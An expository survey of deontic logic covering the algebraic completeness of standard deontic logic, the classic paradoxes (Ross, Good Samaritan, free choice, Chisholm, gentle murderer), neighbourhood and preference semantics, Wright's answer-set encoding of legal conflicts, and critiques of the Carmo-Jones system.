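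3. **Representation.** Each element a corresponds to the set of ultrafilters that contain it.

By Stone's theory, different elements correspond to different sets, and "and", "or" and "not" become intersection, union and complement. It remains to show that f becomes the operation of the new frame, meaning that an ultrafilter u contains f(a) exactly when every ultrafilter acceptable from u contains a.

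The left-to-right direction follows immediately from the definition of the relation. For the converse, suppose u does not contain f(a). Let B be the set of all b such that u contains f(b). By the equations for f, B is a filter, and a is not in it. If b × −a were 0 for some b in B, then b ≤ a would hold, and a would be in B. So b × −a is nonzero for every b in B, and some ultrafilter t contains −a and every member of B. This t is acceptable from u and does not contain a.

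Seriality follows in the same way. If f(0) = 0, then 0 is not in B, so B is a proper filter and extends to an ultrafilter, which is acceptable from u.

Blackburn, de Rijke and Venema, in *Modal Logic*, call the Jónsson-Tarski theorem the key technical result behind the duality of algebras and relational structures. Jónsson and Tarski did not develop it for that purpose; Tarski came to the subject from the algebra of relations, and their paper does not mention modal logic. Goldblatt reports that modal logicians overlooked the paper and were still rediscovering and publishing its results fifteen years later. Kripke found the paper when his own was almost finished, and in 1962 Tarski told him that he could not see a connection with Kripke's work.

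### Formulas as elements

To prove completeness, one applies this construction to an algebra made out of the logic itself, the Lindenbaum-Tarski algebra. Two formulas count as the same element if SDL proves them equivalent. Write [p] for the class of all formulas provably equivalent to p, and define

[p] × [q] = [p ∧ q], [p] + [q] = [p ∨ q], −[p] = [¬p], f([p]) = [Op].

The last definition requires Op and Oq to be provably equivalent whenever p and q are, which necessitation and K guarantee. The element 1 is the class of all theorems, and 0 is the class of all formulas that SDL refutes. Necessitation then gives f(1) = 1. SDL proves O(p ∧ q) ↔ (Op ∧ Oq), which gives the second equation, and ¬O⊥, which gives f(0) = 0.

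Let each sentence letter p stand for its own class [p]. The value of any formula A is then [A], which equals 1 exactly when A is a theorem. So a formula that SDL does not prove is not valid in this algebra, and we have shown this without using possible worlds. Pattinson, in *The Many Faces of Modal Logic*, calls this kind of completeness "easy" and its one lemma trivial. It is easy because the algebra is just the proof system in another notation.

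The worlds have to be ultrafilters, because with infinitely many sentence letters the algebra has no atoms (minimal non-zero elements). If p is a consistent formula and q is a letter that does not occur in it, then p ∧ q is consistent and strictly stronger than p, so [p] is not an atom.

If SDL does not prove a formula A, then [A] is not 1, so −[A] is not 0 and some ultrafilter u contains −[A]. The valuation makes each letter p true at exactly the ultrafilters that contain [p]. By the representation theorem, every formula is then true at exactly the ultrafilters that contain its class, so A is false at u. The frame is serial, so SDL is complete for serial Kripke models.

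An ultrafilter of this algebra corresponds to a maximal consistent set of formulas, and the frame is the canonical model of the previous section under another description. Algebraic completeness holds for every normal modal logic, by the same short argument. Completeness for frames can fail, because the Lindenbaum-Tarski algebra is only part of the algebra of all sets of ultrafilters, and an equation that is true in the part may be false in the larger algebra. For this reason, some normal logics are complete for no class of frames. SDL does not have this problem, because f(0) = 0 remains true in the larger algebra.

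### Demands without end

Algebras also include models that no relation can produce. For example, suppose a code requires a very rich donor to give more than n pounds, for every number n. Let world n be the one where she gives exactly n pounds, and let a set of worlds be obligatory if it contains all but finitely many worlds. The obligatory sets form a proper filter, so all three equations hold. Any finite number of the demands can be met together, but no world meets them all. No world is therefore acceptable, and in a Kripke model on these worlds a contradiction would be obligatory.

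In this algebra each exact sum is forbidden, since she ought to give more, but giving some sum or other is permitted. Von Wright's distribution principle still holds for any two propositions, and so for any finite number, which is all he claimed. It fails for the infinite disjunction "0 pounds or 1 pound or 2 pounds ...". The infinite version holds in every Kripke model, because if the disjunction is true at an acceptable world, one of its disjuncts is true there too. Jónsson and Tarski proved that, on an algebra of all sets of worlds, an operation g comes from a relation exactly when it satisfies this infinite distribution and g(0) = 0.

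Their construction repairs the donor's case by adding ultrafilters in which her gift exceeds every whole number. These ultrafilters are hard to regard as ways things might be. They don't change the theorems of SDL, because a formula contains only finitely many letters, but they matter to anyone who hoped acceptable worlds would explain what obligation is. The completeness theorem guarantees enough points to falsify every non-theorem, but not that those points are possible courses of action.

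### Computing with the algebra, and changing it

The relational form is usually better for calculation. A frame with k worlds has an algebra with 2ᵏ elements, so 32 worlds give more than four billion elements. J. C. C. McKinsey used finite algebras in 1941 to show that the modal systems S2 and S4 are decidable, but his bound on the size of the algebra for S2 was doubly exponential in the number of subformulas. Lemmon and Dana Scott later obtained finite models by merging the worlds that agree on every subformula, which leaves at most 2ⁿ worlds for n subformulas. Goldblatt adds that binary relations are much easier to visualise and construct than operators on Boolean algebras.

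The algebraic form makes the logic easier to change, because each equation can be dropped separately. Without f(0) = 0, the logic is K. Keeping f(0) = 0 but dropping the half of the second equation that combines separate obligations allows the logic to represent the woman with two incompatible promises. On the four-element algebra, let f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1 for every other a. Each promise is then binding, but their conjunction, 0, is not. Segerberg's weakest system places no condition on f. Its models assign to each world an arbitrary collection of obligatory sets, which need not be a filter.

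Even there, f is still a function on elements, so it cannot separate provably equivalent formulas. If f also preserves the order, inferences from an obligation to its consequences that look wrong in a Kripke model look equally wrong in the algebra. Because f takes one proposition at a time, it also cannot represent a conditional norm as a single item. To represent such norms, subordination algebras, described in a later section, replace the function with a relation between two elements.

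## Where standard deontic logic gives wrong verdicts

SDL proves some obligations that hardly anyone would accept when they are stated in plain English. Logicians call these results paradoxes and use them to test new systems. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes them as "sanity checks" and groups many of them by the rule responsible. Many come from a rule, usually called inheritance, that was already derived from necessitation and K: if p → q is a theorem, so is Op → Oq.

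### The letter and the robbery

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published the simplest example in 1941. In standard deontic logic, if John ought to mail a letter, then he ought to mail it or burn it. This follows by inheritance, since m → (m ∨ b) is a tautology and so Om implies O(m ∨ b). The conclusion seems odd because John could burn the letter and claim to have met an obligation.

The usual reply is that the conclusion is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would say only that he ought to mail it or burn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Hector-Neri Castañeda. The semantics supports the reply. If Om is true, John mails the letter at every acceptable world, so O(m ∨ b) doesn't permit him to burn it instead.

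The reply is less convincing if we count fulfilled obligations. *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) has a version with two independent duties, to post a letter and to water the plants. Inheritance adds an obligation to post the letter or not water the plants. Someone who neglects both duties fulfils this added obligation by not watering the plants. Inheritance is therefore harmless for judging only whether an act is permitted, but anyone grading partial compliance needs to keep the original duties separate from the obligations derived from them.

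Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 is harder to explain away, because its conclusion looks false, not just uninformative. Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this means O(h ∧ r), where h is "Jones helps Smith" and r is "someone has robbed Smith", then O(r) follows, and the robbery ought to have happened. Lennart Åqvist found a variant in 1967 whose conclusion also looks false. A guard ought to know that thieves are robbing the bank. Since knowledge implies truth, it follows that thieves ought to be robbing the bank.

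Schwarz suggests that the context changes between premise and conclusion. When we say that Jones ought to stop Smith's bleeding, we consider only worlds where Smith is injured, but when we ask whether Smith ought to be bleeding at all, we also consider worlds where nobody hurt him. The inference is valid if we keep to either set of worlds, so the mistake is to switch between them. This is a good defence of inheritance, but the formula O(h ∧ r) does not show which circumstances are fixed, so somebody has to keep track of them outside the logic.

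### Free choice permission

A host who says "you may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room" normally leaves the choice to the guest. In SDL, P(s ∨ g) means only that at least one of the two is permitted. The obvious remedy is to add a free choice axiom:

FC: P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

The result is disastrous, as McNamara shows:

1. Pp. Assumption.
2. P(p ∨ q). From 1, because p entails p ∨ q.
3. Pp ∧ Pq. From 2 by FC.
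4. Pq. From 3.

So if anything is permitted, everything is. Then nothing can be obligatory, because Op implies Pp by axiom D, which now implies P¬p, which means that p is not obligatory. But SDL proves that every tautology is obligatory, so SDL with FC is inconsistent.

Line 2 depends on inheritance, but giving up inheritance doesn't solve the problem. Any proposition p is equivalent to (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q). If equivalent formulas can replace each other inside P, FC lets us derive P(p ∧ q) from Pp. In Schwarz's example, permission to have a cookie then implies permission to have a cookie and burn down the house. Every semantics that treats propositions as sets of worlds allows this replacement.

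Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen replied in 1971 that the host's "or" works like "and", so the correct translation is Ps ∧ Pg. Others keep the disjunction but distinguish weak permission, the absence of a prohibition, from a strong permission with its own logic. Even for strong permission, *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that logicians must restrict free choice or abandon it. Its guarded version allows the step from a strong permission for "p or q" to a strong permission for p only if p is weakly permitted. This blocks the cookie argument, because arson is forbidden. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also has a guarded version, and gives an example where unrestricted free choice yields a permission not to pay a bill.

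The guard depends on a complete list of prohibitions. If the code does not forbid arson, arson is weakly permitted and the argument goes through again. Segerberg's logic, discussed in a later section, takes free choice as an axiom for actions.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a problem that convinced most deontic logicians that SDL needed more than small repairs. Consider four sentences:

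- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once another obligation has been violated. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) notes that any translation should keep the four sentences consistent and logically independent. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the most direct translation is inconsistent:

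1. Og. Premise.
2. O(g → t). Premise.
3. ¬g → O¬t. Premise.
4. ¬g. Premise.
5. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot). Axiom K.
6. Og → Ot. From 2 and 5.
7. Ot. From 1 and 6.
8. O¬t. From 3 and 4.
9. Ot → ¬O¬t. Axiom D.
10. ¬O¬t. From 7 and 9, contradicting 8.

Premises 2 and 3 are both conditionals, but O applies to the whole conditional in one and only to the consequent in the other. Giving them the same form removes the inconsistency, but one premise then follows from the others.

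| Change | New formula | Follows from | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| O outside in both | O(¬g → ¬t) replaces premise 3 | Og | g → (¬g → ¬t) is a tautology |
| O inside in both | g → Ot replaces premise 2 | ¬g | A conditional with a false antecedent is true |

These translations also make too much derivable. Og implies O(¬g → t) as well as O(¬g → ¬t), so the first change leaves no way to distinguish good advice from bad for a Jones who stays at home. The second change has a similar fault, because ¬g implies g → O¬t as well as g → Ot. The only other option, making both changes, has both faults.

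Prior had noticed a related problem in 1954 with von Wright's reading of O(A → B) as commitment. If A is forbidden, O(A → B) holds for every B, so on this reading a forbidden act commits the agent to everything. McNamara reports that nearly everyone agrees that no combination of a one-place O with the ordinary "if ... then" can express Chisholm's third sentence. The most common reply introduces a two-place operator, "q is obligatory given p", which is true when q holds at the best worlds where p is true, as the next section explains.

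### The gentle murderer

James Forrester's 1984 example combines a contrary-to-duty obligation with inheritance. Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. Let k be "Doe kills his mother" and g be "Doe kills his mother gently".

1. O¬k. Premise.
2. k → Og. Premise.
3. k. Premise.
4. Og. From 2 and 3.
5. g → k. True by the meaning of "gently".
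6. Og → Ok. From 5 by inheritance.
7. Ok. From 4 and 6.
8. ¬O¬k. From 7 by axiom D, contradicting 1.

*Sequent calculi and interpolation for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2019) argues that this is not a proof in SDL. A systematic search for a proof fails because g and k are separate sentence letters and g → k is not a theorem. Inheritance requires the conditional to be a theorem, not merely true. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) states inheritance without this requirement, as the formula (p → q) → (Op → Oq), which SDL does not prove. In the two-world promise model, let p be "she keeps her promise" and q a contradiction. At world 1, where she breaks her promise, p → q and Op are both true, but Oq is false.

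This only postpones the problem, because a gentle killing is a killing by definition. If we write "kills gently" as k ∧ s, where s describes the manner, line 5 becomes a tautology and the proof succeeds. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1985 that the difficulty lies in the scope of "ought", which applies to the manner of the killing and not to the killing itself. This is hard to express in SDL because Doe kills nobody at the acceptable worlds, so no killing there could be gentle. Lou Goble criticised the scope solution and rejected inheritance instead.

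Rejecting the inheritance rule also blocks plausible inferences. If Doe must not kill his mother, then surely he must not kill her gently or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, while dancing. These conclusions rely on inheritance too, since not killing her entails not killing her gently. A logic without the rule needs some other way to derive specific prohibitions from a general one.

Forrester's pattern also occurs in ordinary regulations. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* discusses one rule that forbids fences and another that requires any fence to be white. Because a white fence is a fence, the second rule contradicts the first in the same way. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* removes the contradiction in the murder case by encoding the rules so that every possible killing is gentle. But this also excludes brutal killings, which violate both rules and which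 the second rule was meant to cover.

### Conflicts of duty

Suppose the woman with two incompatible promises has told one friend that she will meet Jones now, and another that she will not. If both promises bind her, Oj and O¬j are true, which contradicts D. Dropping D removes the contradiction but leaves a different problem:

1. Oj. Premise.
2. O¬j. Premise.
3. O(j ∧ ¬j). From 1 and 2, because obligations combine.
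4. (j ∧ ¬j) → q. Tautology, for any q.
5. O(j ∧ ¬j) → Oq. From 4 by inheritance.
6. Oq. From 3 and 5.

Everything is now obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion. As Schwarz remarks, making two incompatible promises does not oblige anyone to kill the Prime Minister. Unless one promise overrides the other, a logic that allows conflicts must block line 3, 4 or 5.

### Neighbourhood semantics

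Dana Scott and Richard Montague developed a semantics that makes lines 3 and 5 optional. It replaces the relation of a Kripke model with a function N, which assigns to each world w a collection N(w) of sets of worlds, the propositions required at w. Op is true at w if the set of worlds where p is true belongs to N(w), and Pp is true at w if the set of worlds where p is false does not belong to N(w). In the algebraic terms of the previous section, N(w) contains X exactly when w belongs to f(X).

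With no conditions on N, the logic is E, whose only deontic rule is that equivalent formulas can replace each other inside O. Each condition on N(w) adds a principle of SDL.

| Condition on N(w) | Principle | What its absence allows | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains W | Tautologies are obligatory | Codes that require nothing | Very little in practice |
| If it contains X, it contains every larger set | Inheritance | Om without O(m ∨ b); O(h ∧ r) without Or | Specific prohibitions from general ones |
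| If it contains X and Y, it contains X ∩ Y | Obligations combine | Conflicts without an impossible obligation | A duty to do both of two compatible things |
| It never contains both X and its complement | D | Conflicts | A guarantee that obligations are consistent |

The first three conditions together give K, and all four give SDL. If only the first two hold, obligations can conflict even though no contradiction is obligatory, as in the four-element algebra of the previous section.

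E even makes Chisholm's sentences consistent and independent if we put O outside both conditionals, because Og no longer implies O(¬g → ¬t). But Jones then gets almost no guidance from the formulas. He can't infer Ot from Og and O(g → t), and he still can't infer O¬t from ¬g and O(¬g → ¬t).

Free choice remains untenable, because the cookie argument relies only on replacing equivalents. A semantics that blocks the argument must distinguish propositions that are true at the same worlds. Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics does this by assigning to each sentence the states that make it true. A state of rain is enough to make "it is raining" true. "It is raining and sunny, or raining and not sunny" needs a larger state that also settles whether it is sunny.

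### The cost of tolerating conflict

Blocking explosion also blocks some good arguments. Suppose Smith ought to fight in a war or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. Then he ought to perform alternative service. To derive this, we combine the two obligations into O((f ∨ a) ∧ ¬f), and inheritance gives Oa. A logic that lacks either rule cannot derive this conclusion. Paraconsistent logics keep both rules, but in them a contradiction does not imply everything, which blocks line 4. Most of them cannot derive Oa either, because they do not allow the step from f ∨ a and ¬f to a.

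Some logicians restrict the rules instead of dropping them. Ava Thomas Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, lists three restrictions and writes that each prevents explosion. The simplest lets two obligations combine if they are logically consistent, but it does not prevent explosion if inheritance remains unrestricted. Inheritance lets us derive O(p ∨ q) from Op. This is consistent with O¬p, so the two combine into O((p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p), and Oq follows for an unrelated q. A stricter rule lets obligations combine only if doing both is permitted. It blocks this argument, but Smith's conclusion then needs an extra premise, that he may perform alternative service without fighting.

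Weakening SDL to allow conflicting obligations can also block conclusions about unrelated duties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person with conflicting obligations about meeting Jones also ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand him a letter if she visits him. If we drop combination, inheritance or the classical treatment of contradictions, we can no longer conclude that she ought to hand over the letter. Adaptive logics avoid this by suspending the rules of SDL only for the conflicting obligations.

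### Wright's case for exposing conflicts

Wright thinks that a logic of law should not aim to tolerate conflicting duties. She wants to program "rightful machines", autonomous machines that respect the authority of legitimate law, and she starts from Immanuel Kant's claim that duties cannot collide. She argues that this claim is false as a description of legislation. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs and another may forbid stopping in front of military bases. The two laws conflict if a local agency puts up a stop sign outside a base. She therefore reads Kant's claim as a demand on the laws that a state enforces. On Kant's view, people who disagree about their rights need a public authority to settle the matter, and contradictory laws leave it unsettled.

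Wright's main example comes from the Argentine legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires punishment for anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. A logic with restricted inheritance implies both that the court must punish the minor and that it must not, but blocks the further conclusion that the court must imprison the minor. Wright objects that this prevents an explosion without helping the court to decide. A real court would add an exception to one of the statutes or rank one above the other.

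Wright implements this idea in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which rules can have "unless" clauses. An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that the program's rules and facts support. Wright gives each statute the clause "unless this rule is qualified". For the young killer, the program finds three answer sets. One qualifies the homicide rule, one qualifies the rule about minors, and the third qualifies both. Another line of the program eliminates the third set by requiring a ruling on punishment. Cautious reasoning would accept only what the remaining two sets share, that a minor has killed someone. Wright instead requires selecting exactly one of them.

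In her other example, a person shoots an attacker after trying to retreat. The program again returns two answer sets, one in which the shooting is forbidden and one in which it is permitted. Criminal law has long accepted self-defence as a justification, so Wright adds that exception to the murder rule, and the program then returns only the second. She keeps the general "unless" clause for later cases, such as necessity or insanity.

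This approach handles Tom's letter better than the tolerant logics do. If we keep as many of the obligations as consistency allows, we have to drop one of the two about Jones, but the duties to visit Tom and hand over the letter remain whichever one we drop. We can apply all of SDL to each consistent set.

But the program does not choose between the sets. In the self-defence case, Wright made the choice herself, relying on settled law. A self-driving car approaching the stop sign outside the base has to act before any court or legislature has ruled, and requiring it to select one answer set gives it no basis for choosing whether to stop or drive on. The program also exposes a conflict only when the facts it receives trigger both rules, so finding no conflict in one case doesn't show that the laws are consistent.

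Wright's objection to tolerating conflicts is strongest where an authority can amend the rules and must decide what to enforce. She limits her argument to law, and it does not easily apply to the woman with two promises. Nobody has the authority to rewrite the woman's promises, and adding an exception to one of them would imply that breaking it wronged no one. A conflict-tolerant logic keeps both obligations in force, so it can represent that she owes an apology to whichever friend she lets down.

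## Conditional obligation and rankings of worlds

SDL divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every world where a robbery has happened is unacceptable, but it is still better for Jones to help the victim than to walk past him. Logicians therefore replaced the set of acceptable worlds with a ranking of worlds. In Schwarz's example, someone who misses the deadline for her tax return breaks one rule if she pays the fine and two if she doesn't. If she misses the deadline, she ought to pay the fine, because she pays it in the best of the worlds where she is late.

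A preference model consists of a non-empty set of worlds, a relation ≥ ("at least as good as") between them, and an assignment V as before. One world is better than another if it is at least as good and the converse does not hold. A p-world is a world where p is true, and it is a best p-world if no other p-world is better. The basic operator now takes two propositions:

- O(q/p), "q is obligatory given p", is true if q is true at all the best p-worlds.
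- P(q/p), "q is permitted given p", means ¬O(¬q/p).
- Op means O(p/⊤), where ⊤ is a tautology. It is true if p is true at the best worlds of all.

O(q/p) is a single operator, not a compound of O and "if ... then", and logics built on it are called dyadic. Bengt Hansson proposed this semantics in 1969. Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic* lists Sven Danielsson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis among the other pioneers. Lennart Åqvist later organised the field around three axiom systems, E, F and G.

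### The surgeon's four worlds

Chisholm's puzzle keeps its structure if we replace Jones with a surgeon. She ought to perform an operation (s). If she performs it, she ought to tell the patient that she will (t). If she does not perform it, she ought not to tell him that she will. In fact, she does not perform it. We can rank the four possible worlds by the number of violations in each.

| World | s | t | Violations |
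|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true | 0 |
| w₂ | true | false | 1 |
| w₃ | false | false | 1 |
| w₄ | false | true | 2 |

All three norms hold on this ranking:

- **Os.** The best world is w₁, and s is true there.
- **O(t/s).** The s-worlds are w₁ and w₂. The better is w₁, where t is true.
- **O(¬t/¬s).** The worlds where s is false are w₃ and w₄. The better is w₃, where t is false.

If w₃ is the actual world, the fourth sentence, ¬s, is also true, so the four sentences are consistent. They are also independent. Swapping w₁ and w₂ in the ranking makes only O(t/s) false, and swapping w₃ and w₄ makes only O(¬t/¬s) false. Moving w₃ above w₁, with the rest of the ranking unchanged, makes only Os false. If w₁ is the actual world, only ¬s is false. No translation into SDL made the sentences both consistent and independent.

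All three norms hold whenever w₁ is better than the other worlds and w₃ is better than w₄, so they require less information than the numbers provide. It makes no difference whether failing to operate is worse than operating without telling the patient, so counting violations can treat the two as equally bad.

An obligation can lapse when we add to its condition. Telling the patient is obligatory given ⊤ but forbidden given ¬s. Conditional obligation also resolves Forrester's case of the gentle murderer. Doe ought not to kill his mother (O¬k), but if he kills her, he ought to do it gently (O(g/k)). Since a gentle killing is a killing, O(g/k) implies O(k/k) by inheritance, but it does not imply Ok. O(k/k) is trivially true because k is true at every k-world. The English sentence "if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her" sounds appalling, however, so O(q/p) does not exactly translate the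 English conditional. Inheritance also still holds under any fixed condition, so it still follows that John ought to mail Ross's letter or burn it.

### Factual and deontic detachment

At w₃ the surgeon doesn't operate (¬s), and if she doesn't operate she ought not to tell the patient that she will (O(¬t/¬s)). On the ranking it doesn't follow that she ought not to tell him (O¬t), although it seems to. O¬t is false because t is true at the best world. In fact Ot is true, but if she tells him and still doesn't operate, she ends up in w₄, the worst world.

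Two principles would take us from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one:

- **Factual detachment:** from p and O(q/p), infer Oq.
- **Deontic detachment:** from Op and O(q/p), infer Oq.

Hansson's semantics validates deontic detachment. If p is true at all the best worlds, each of them is also a best p-world, so given O(q/p), q is true there too. Factual detachment fails, as w₃ shows. Loewer and Belzer note in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that no consistent extension of SDL can contain both principles. Os and O(t/s) give Ot by deontic detachment, while ¬s and O(¬t/¬s) give O¬t by factual detachment. Accepting both principles therefore leads to the contradiction that Chisholm found, even with the new operator.

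Deontic logicians have therefore tended to choose one principle. Defenders of factual detachment usually read "if p, it ought to be that q" as a conditional with Oq as its consequent, using a stronger conditional than the one in propositional logic. They hold that Os and O(t/s) describe only what the surgeon would ideally do. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Forrester's case makes this view hard to accept. If Doe is going to kill his mother, although he could easily refrain, unrestricted factual detachment obliges him to kill her gently. But he could also refrain from killing her gently, and doing so seems just as forbidden as killing her at all.

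Defenders of deontic detachment reply that people do not escape an obligation by being about to break it. But they have difficulty explaining what a conditional obligation is for if nobody can ever apply it to the facts. Many accept a restricted principle, on which p and O(q/p) yield Oq only if p is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. In Schwarz's models, O depends only on the best of the worlds still open. While the surgeon can still operate, all four worlds are open and Ot holds. Once it is too late, only w₃ and w₄ remain open, and O¬t holds instead.

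This gives sensible advice at each stage, but the O of the present moment can no longer express the violation once it has happened. When only w₃ and w₄ are open, s is false at every open world, so Os is false and O¬s is true, even though the surgeon has failed to do what she ought to have done.

### Carmo and Jones's two kinds of obligation

José Carmo and Andrew Jones keep both of the surgeon's obligations by giving them different operators. They published their logic in 1997 and revised it several times, most recently in 2022. Gabbay and Schlechta (2010), in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations*, set out the version of 2002. Each world w has a set pv(w) of potential versions, the courses of events that were possible in principle, and a smaller set av(w) of actual versions, which are still possible as things stand. A function ob assigns to each set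 of worlds X, called a context, the propositions that are obligatory in X. There are then two one-place operators:

- **Ideal obligation:** Oᵢq is true at w if q is obligatory in the context pv(w) and q is false somewhere in pv(w).
- **Actual obligation:** Oₐq is true at w if q is obligatory in the context av(w) and q is false somewhere in av(w).

Suppose that the surgeon could have operated but has made a final decision not to. At w₃, the potential versions are all four worlds and the actual versions are w₃ and w₄. Let ob(X) contain the propositions that are true at all the best worlds in X. Then Oᵢs, Oᵢt and Oₐ¬t are all true, so ideally she ought to operate and tell the patient, but given her decision she ought not to tell him. Oᵢt and Oₐ¬t do not contradict each other, and Oᵢs ∧ ¬s expresses the violation of her ideal obligation to operate.

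The requirement that q be false somewhere means that nobody has an actual obligation to do what is already inevitable, so O¬s does not return as Oₐ¬s. Gabbay and Schlechta question this requirement because it implies that someone who cannot kill his grandmother has no obligation not to kill her. They ask whether prison inmates would then be exempt from laws.

The logic also does not specify when a decision becomes final. If the surgeon's firm intention is enough to remove w₁ and w₂ from av(w₃), she can change her actual obligations by making up her mind, and Doe can do the same. If only physical impossibility removes them, the logic gives her no guidance while she still could operate but won't. Gabbay and Schlechta prefer to represent time and intentions explicitly, because leaving them implicit often produces counterintuitive results.

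### A condition that proves too much

Much of the later criticism concerns the conditions on ob. Three of them, in Carmo and Jones's lettering, are:

- **(b)** Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context.
- **(d)** If Y is a subset of X and is obligatory in X, then "Y or not X" is obligatory in every context that includes X.
- **(e)** If a proposition is obligatory in a context, it remains obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible.

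Kjos-Hanssen (2020) proved in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* that these three conditions have an absurd consequence. Let h be any proposition unrelated to s, such as "the surgeon wears a hat", and suppose s is obligatory in the context of all worlds.

1. s is obligatory in the context s ∨ ¬h, by (e).
2. s ∨ h is obligatory in the context of all worlds, by (d), because "s, or not (s ∨ ¬h)" is equivalent to s ∨ h.
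3. s ∨ h is obligatory in the context ¬s, by (e).
4. h is obligatory in the context ¬s, by (b), because s ∨ h and h agree wherever s is false.

So if she fails to operate, she ought to wear a hat. The same proof with ¬h in place of h shows that she ought not to wear one.

*Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) describes a later version of the logic as immune to Chisholm's paradox. Chisholm's sentences are consistent in that version, but the conditions the paper lists for it include (b), (d) and (e), so a surgeon who doesn't operate is obliged both to tell the patient and not to tell him.

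The surgeon's ranking shows what is wrong with (e). Telling the patient is obligatory when all four worlds are open, but forbidden when she doesn't operate, even though it is still possible then. Kjos-Hanssen suggests weakening (e) so that standards are relaxed only when necessary. If a narrower context still contains some of the original context's ideal worlds, those are its ideal worlds. The standard may drop only if it contains none of them. A ranking with ties but no gaps always satisfies this condition.

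Carmo and Jones's 2022 version still contains (e). It also contains a condition (f), under which a proposition that is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in their union. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives another odd result from (b), (e) and (f). Suppose that if a student's grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. By (b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, so by (f) it is obligatory given A, B, C or D. By (e) it remains obligatory given B, C or D, where it amounts to C. A student who can't get an A is therefore obliged to get a C, even though a B is available. If we rank the grades in the usual order, B is the best of the three that remain.

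The same paper classifies all finite models of the strongest 1997 system. In each model, either nothing is obligatory, or the only things obligatory in a context are those already true throughout it, or exactly one world is forbidden and the only duty is to avoid it. The surgeon cannot be obliged to operate in any of these models, since she fails to operate at two of the four worlds.

Carmo and Jones had argued that contrary-to-duty obligations should be analysed mainly through what is settled, not through a ranking of worlds. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, took the opposite view and added necessity to the systems of Hansson and Lewis. Later results favour using both. Gabbay and Schlechta found that the truth condition for O(q/p) in the 2002 version already forces ob to behave like a ranking wherever a conditional obligation holds, and they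 proposed combining an explicit ranking with an accessibility relation.

### Which ranking gives which system

In the surgeon's ranking, any two worlds can be compared. In other rankings, some cannot, as when a doctor has one dose and two patients whose claims she cannot compare. "Best" then has two meanings. A p-world is maximal if no p-world is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every p-world. The world where the doctor treats the first patient and the world where she treats the second are both maximal, so she may treat either. Neither is optimal, so there is no best world if "best" means optimal.

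*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) collects the completeness results, most of which are Parent's. Here □p means that p is true at every world, and ◇p means that p is true at some world.

| System | Characteristic axiom | Condition on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| E | None beyond the basic ones | None |
| F | ◇p → (O(q/p) → P(q/p)) | Limited: if there are p-worlds, some are best |
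| F + CM | (O(q/p) ∧ O(r/p)) → O(r/p ∧ q) | Smooth: every p-world is best or worse than a best one |
| F + DR | O(r/p ∨ q) → (O(r/p) ∨ O(r/q)) | Interval order, in finite models |
| G | (P(q/p) ∧ O(r/p)) → O(r/p ∧ q) | Limited and transitive; also total if "best" means maximal |

The axiom of F is the conditional version of D, and it rules out conflicting obligations in any possible situation. CM means that fulfilling one obligation leaves the others in force, and the axiom of G means that using a permission also leaves obligations in force. An interval order compares every pair of worlds but allows for differences too small to notice, so world a may be better than world c even though each is equally as good as world b.

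The axiom of G shows why transitivity matters. Suppose that, given p, q is permitted and r is obligatory. Then q is true at some best p-world w. Let v be any best (p ∧ q)-world. If "best" means optimal, v is at least as good as w, and w is at least as good as every p-world. By transitivity, v is also at least as good as every p-world, so v is a best p-world and r is true there. If "best" means maximal, we know only that w is not better than v. To conclude that v is at least as good as w, we also need totality, which means that of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other.

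In SDL, seriality, reflexivity and transitivity each have their own axiom, but conditions on the ranking do not always have one. Requiring the ranking to be reflexive or total, with no other condition, adds no theorems, and neither does requiring transitivity if "best" means maximal. *LEGO-like Small-Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (2024) simplifies the conditions for finite models, where acyclicity can replace limitedness and transitivity can replace smoothness.

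### Cycles and endless improvement

A ranking from majority votes can be cyclic. Suppose a majority prefers plan a to plan b, another prefers b to plan c, and a third prefers c to a. Given "a or b", a is obligatory, and likewise for the other pairs. But given "a, b or c", no plan is best, so everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted, just as when a Kripke model has no acceptable world. Limitedness excludes such rankings, but it doesn't determine what a legislature should do when its votes have produced one.

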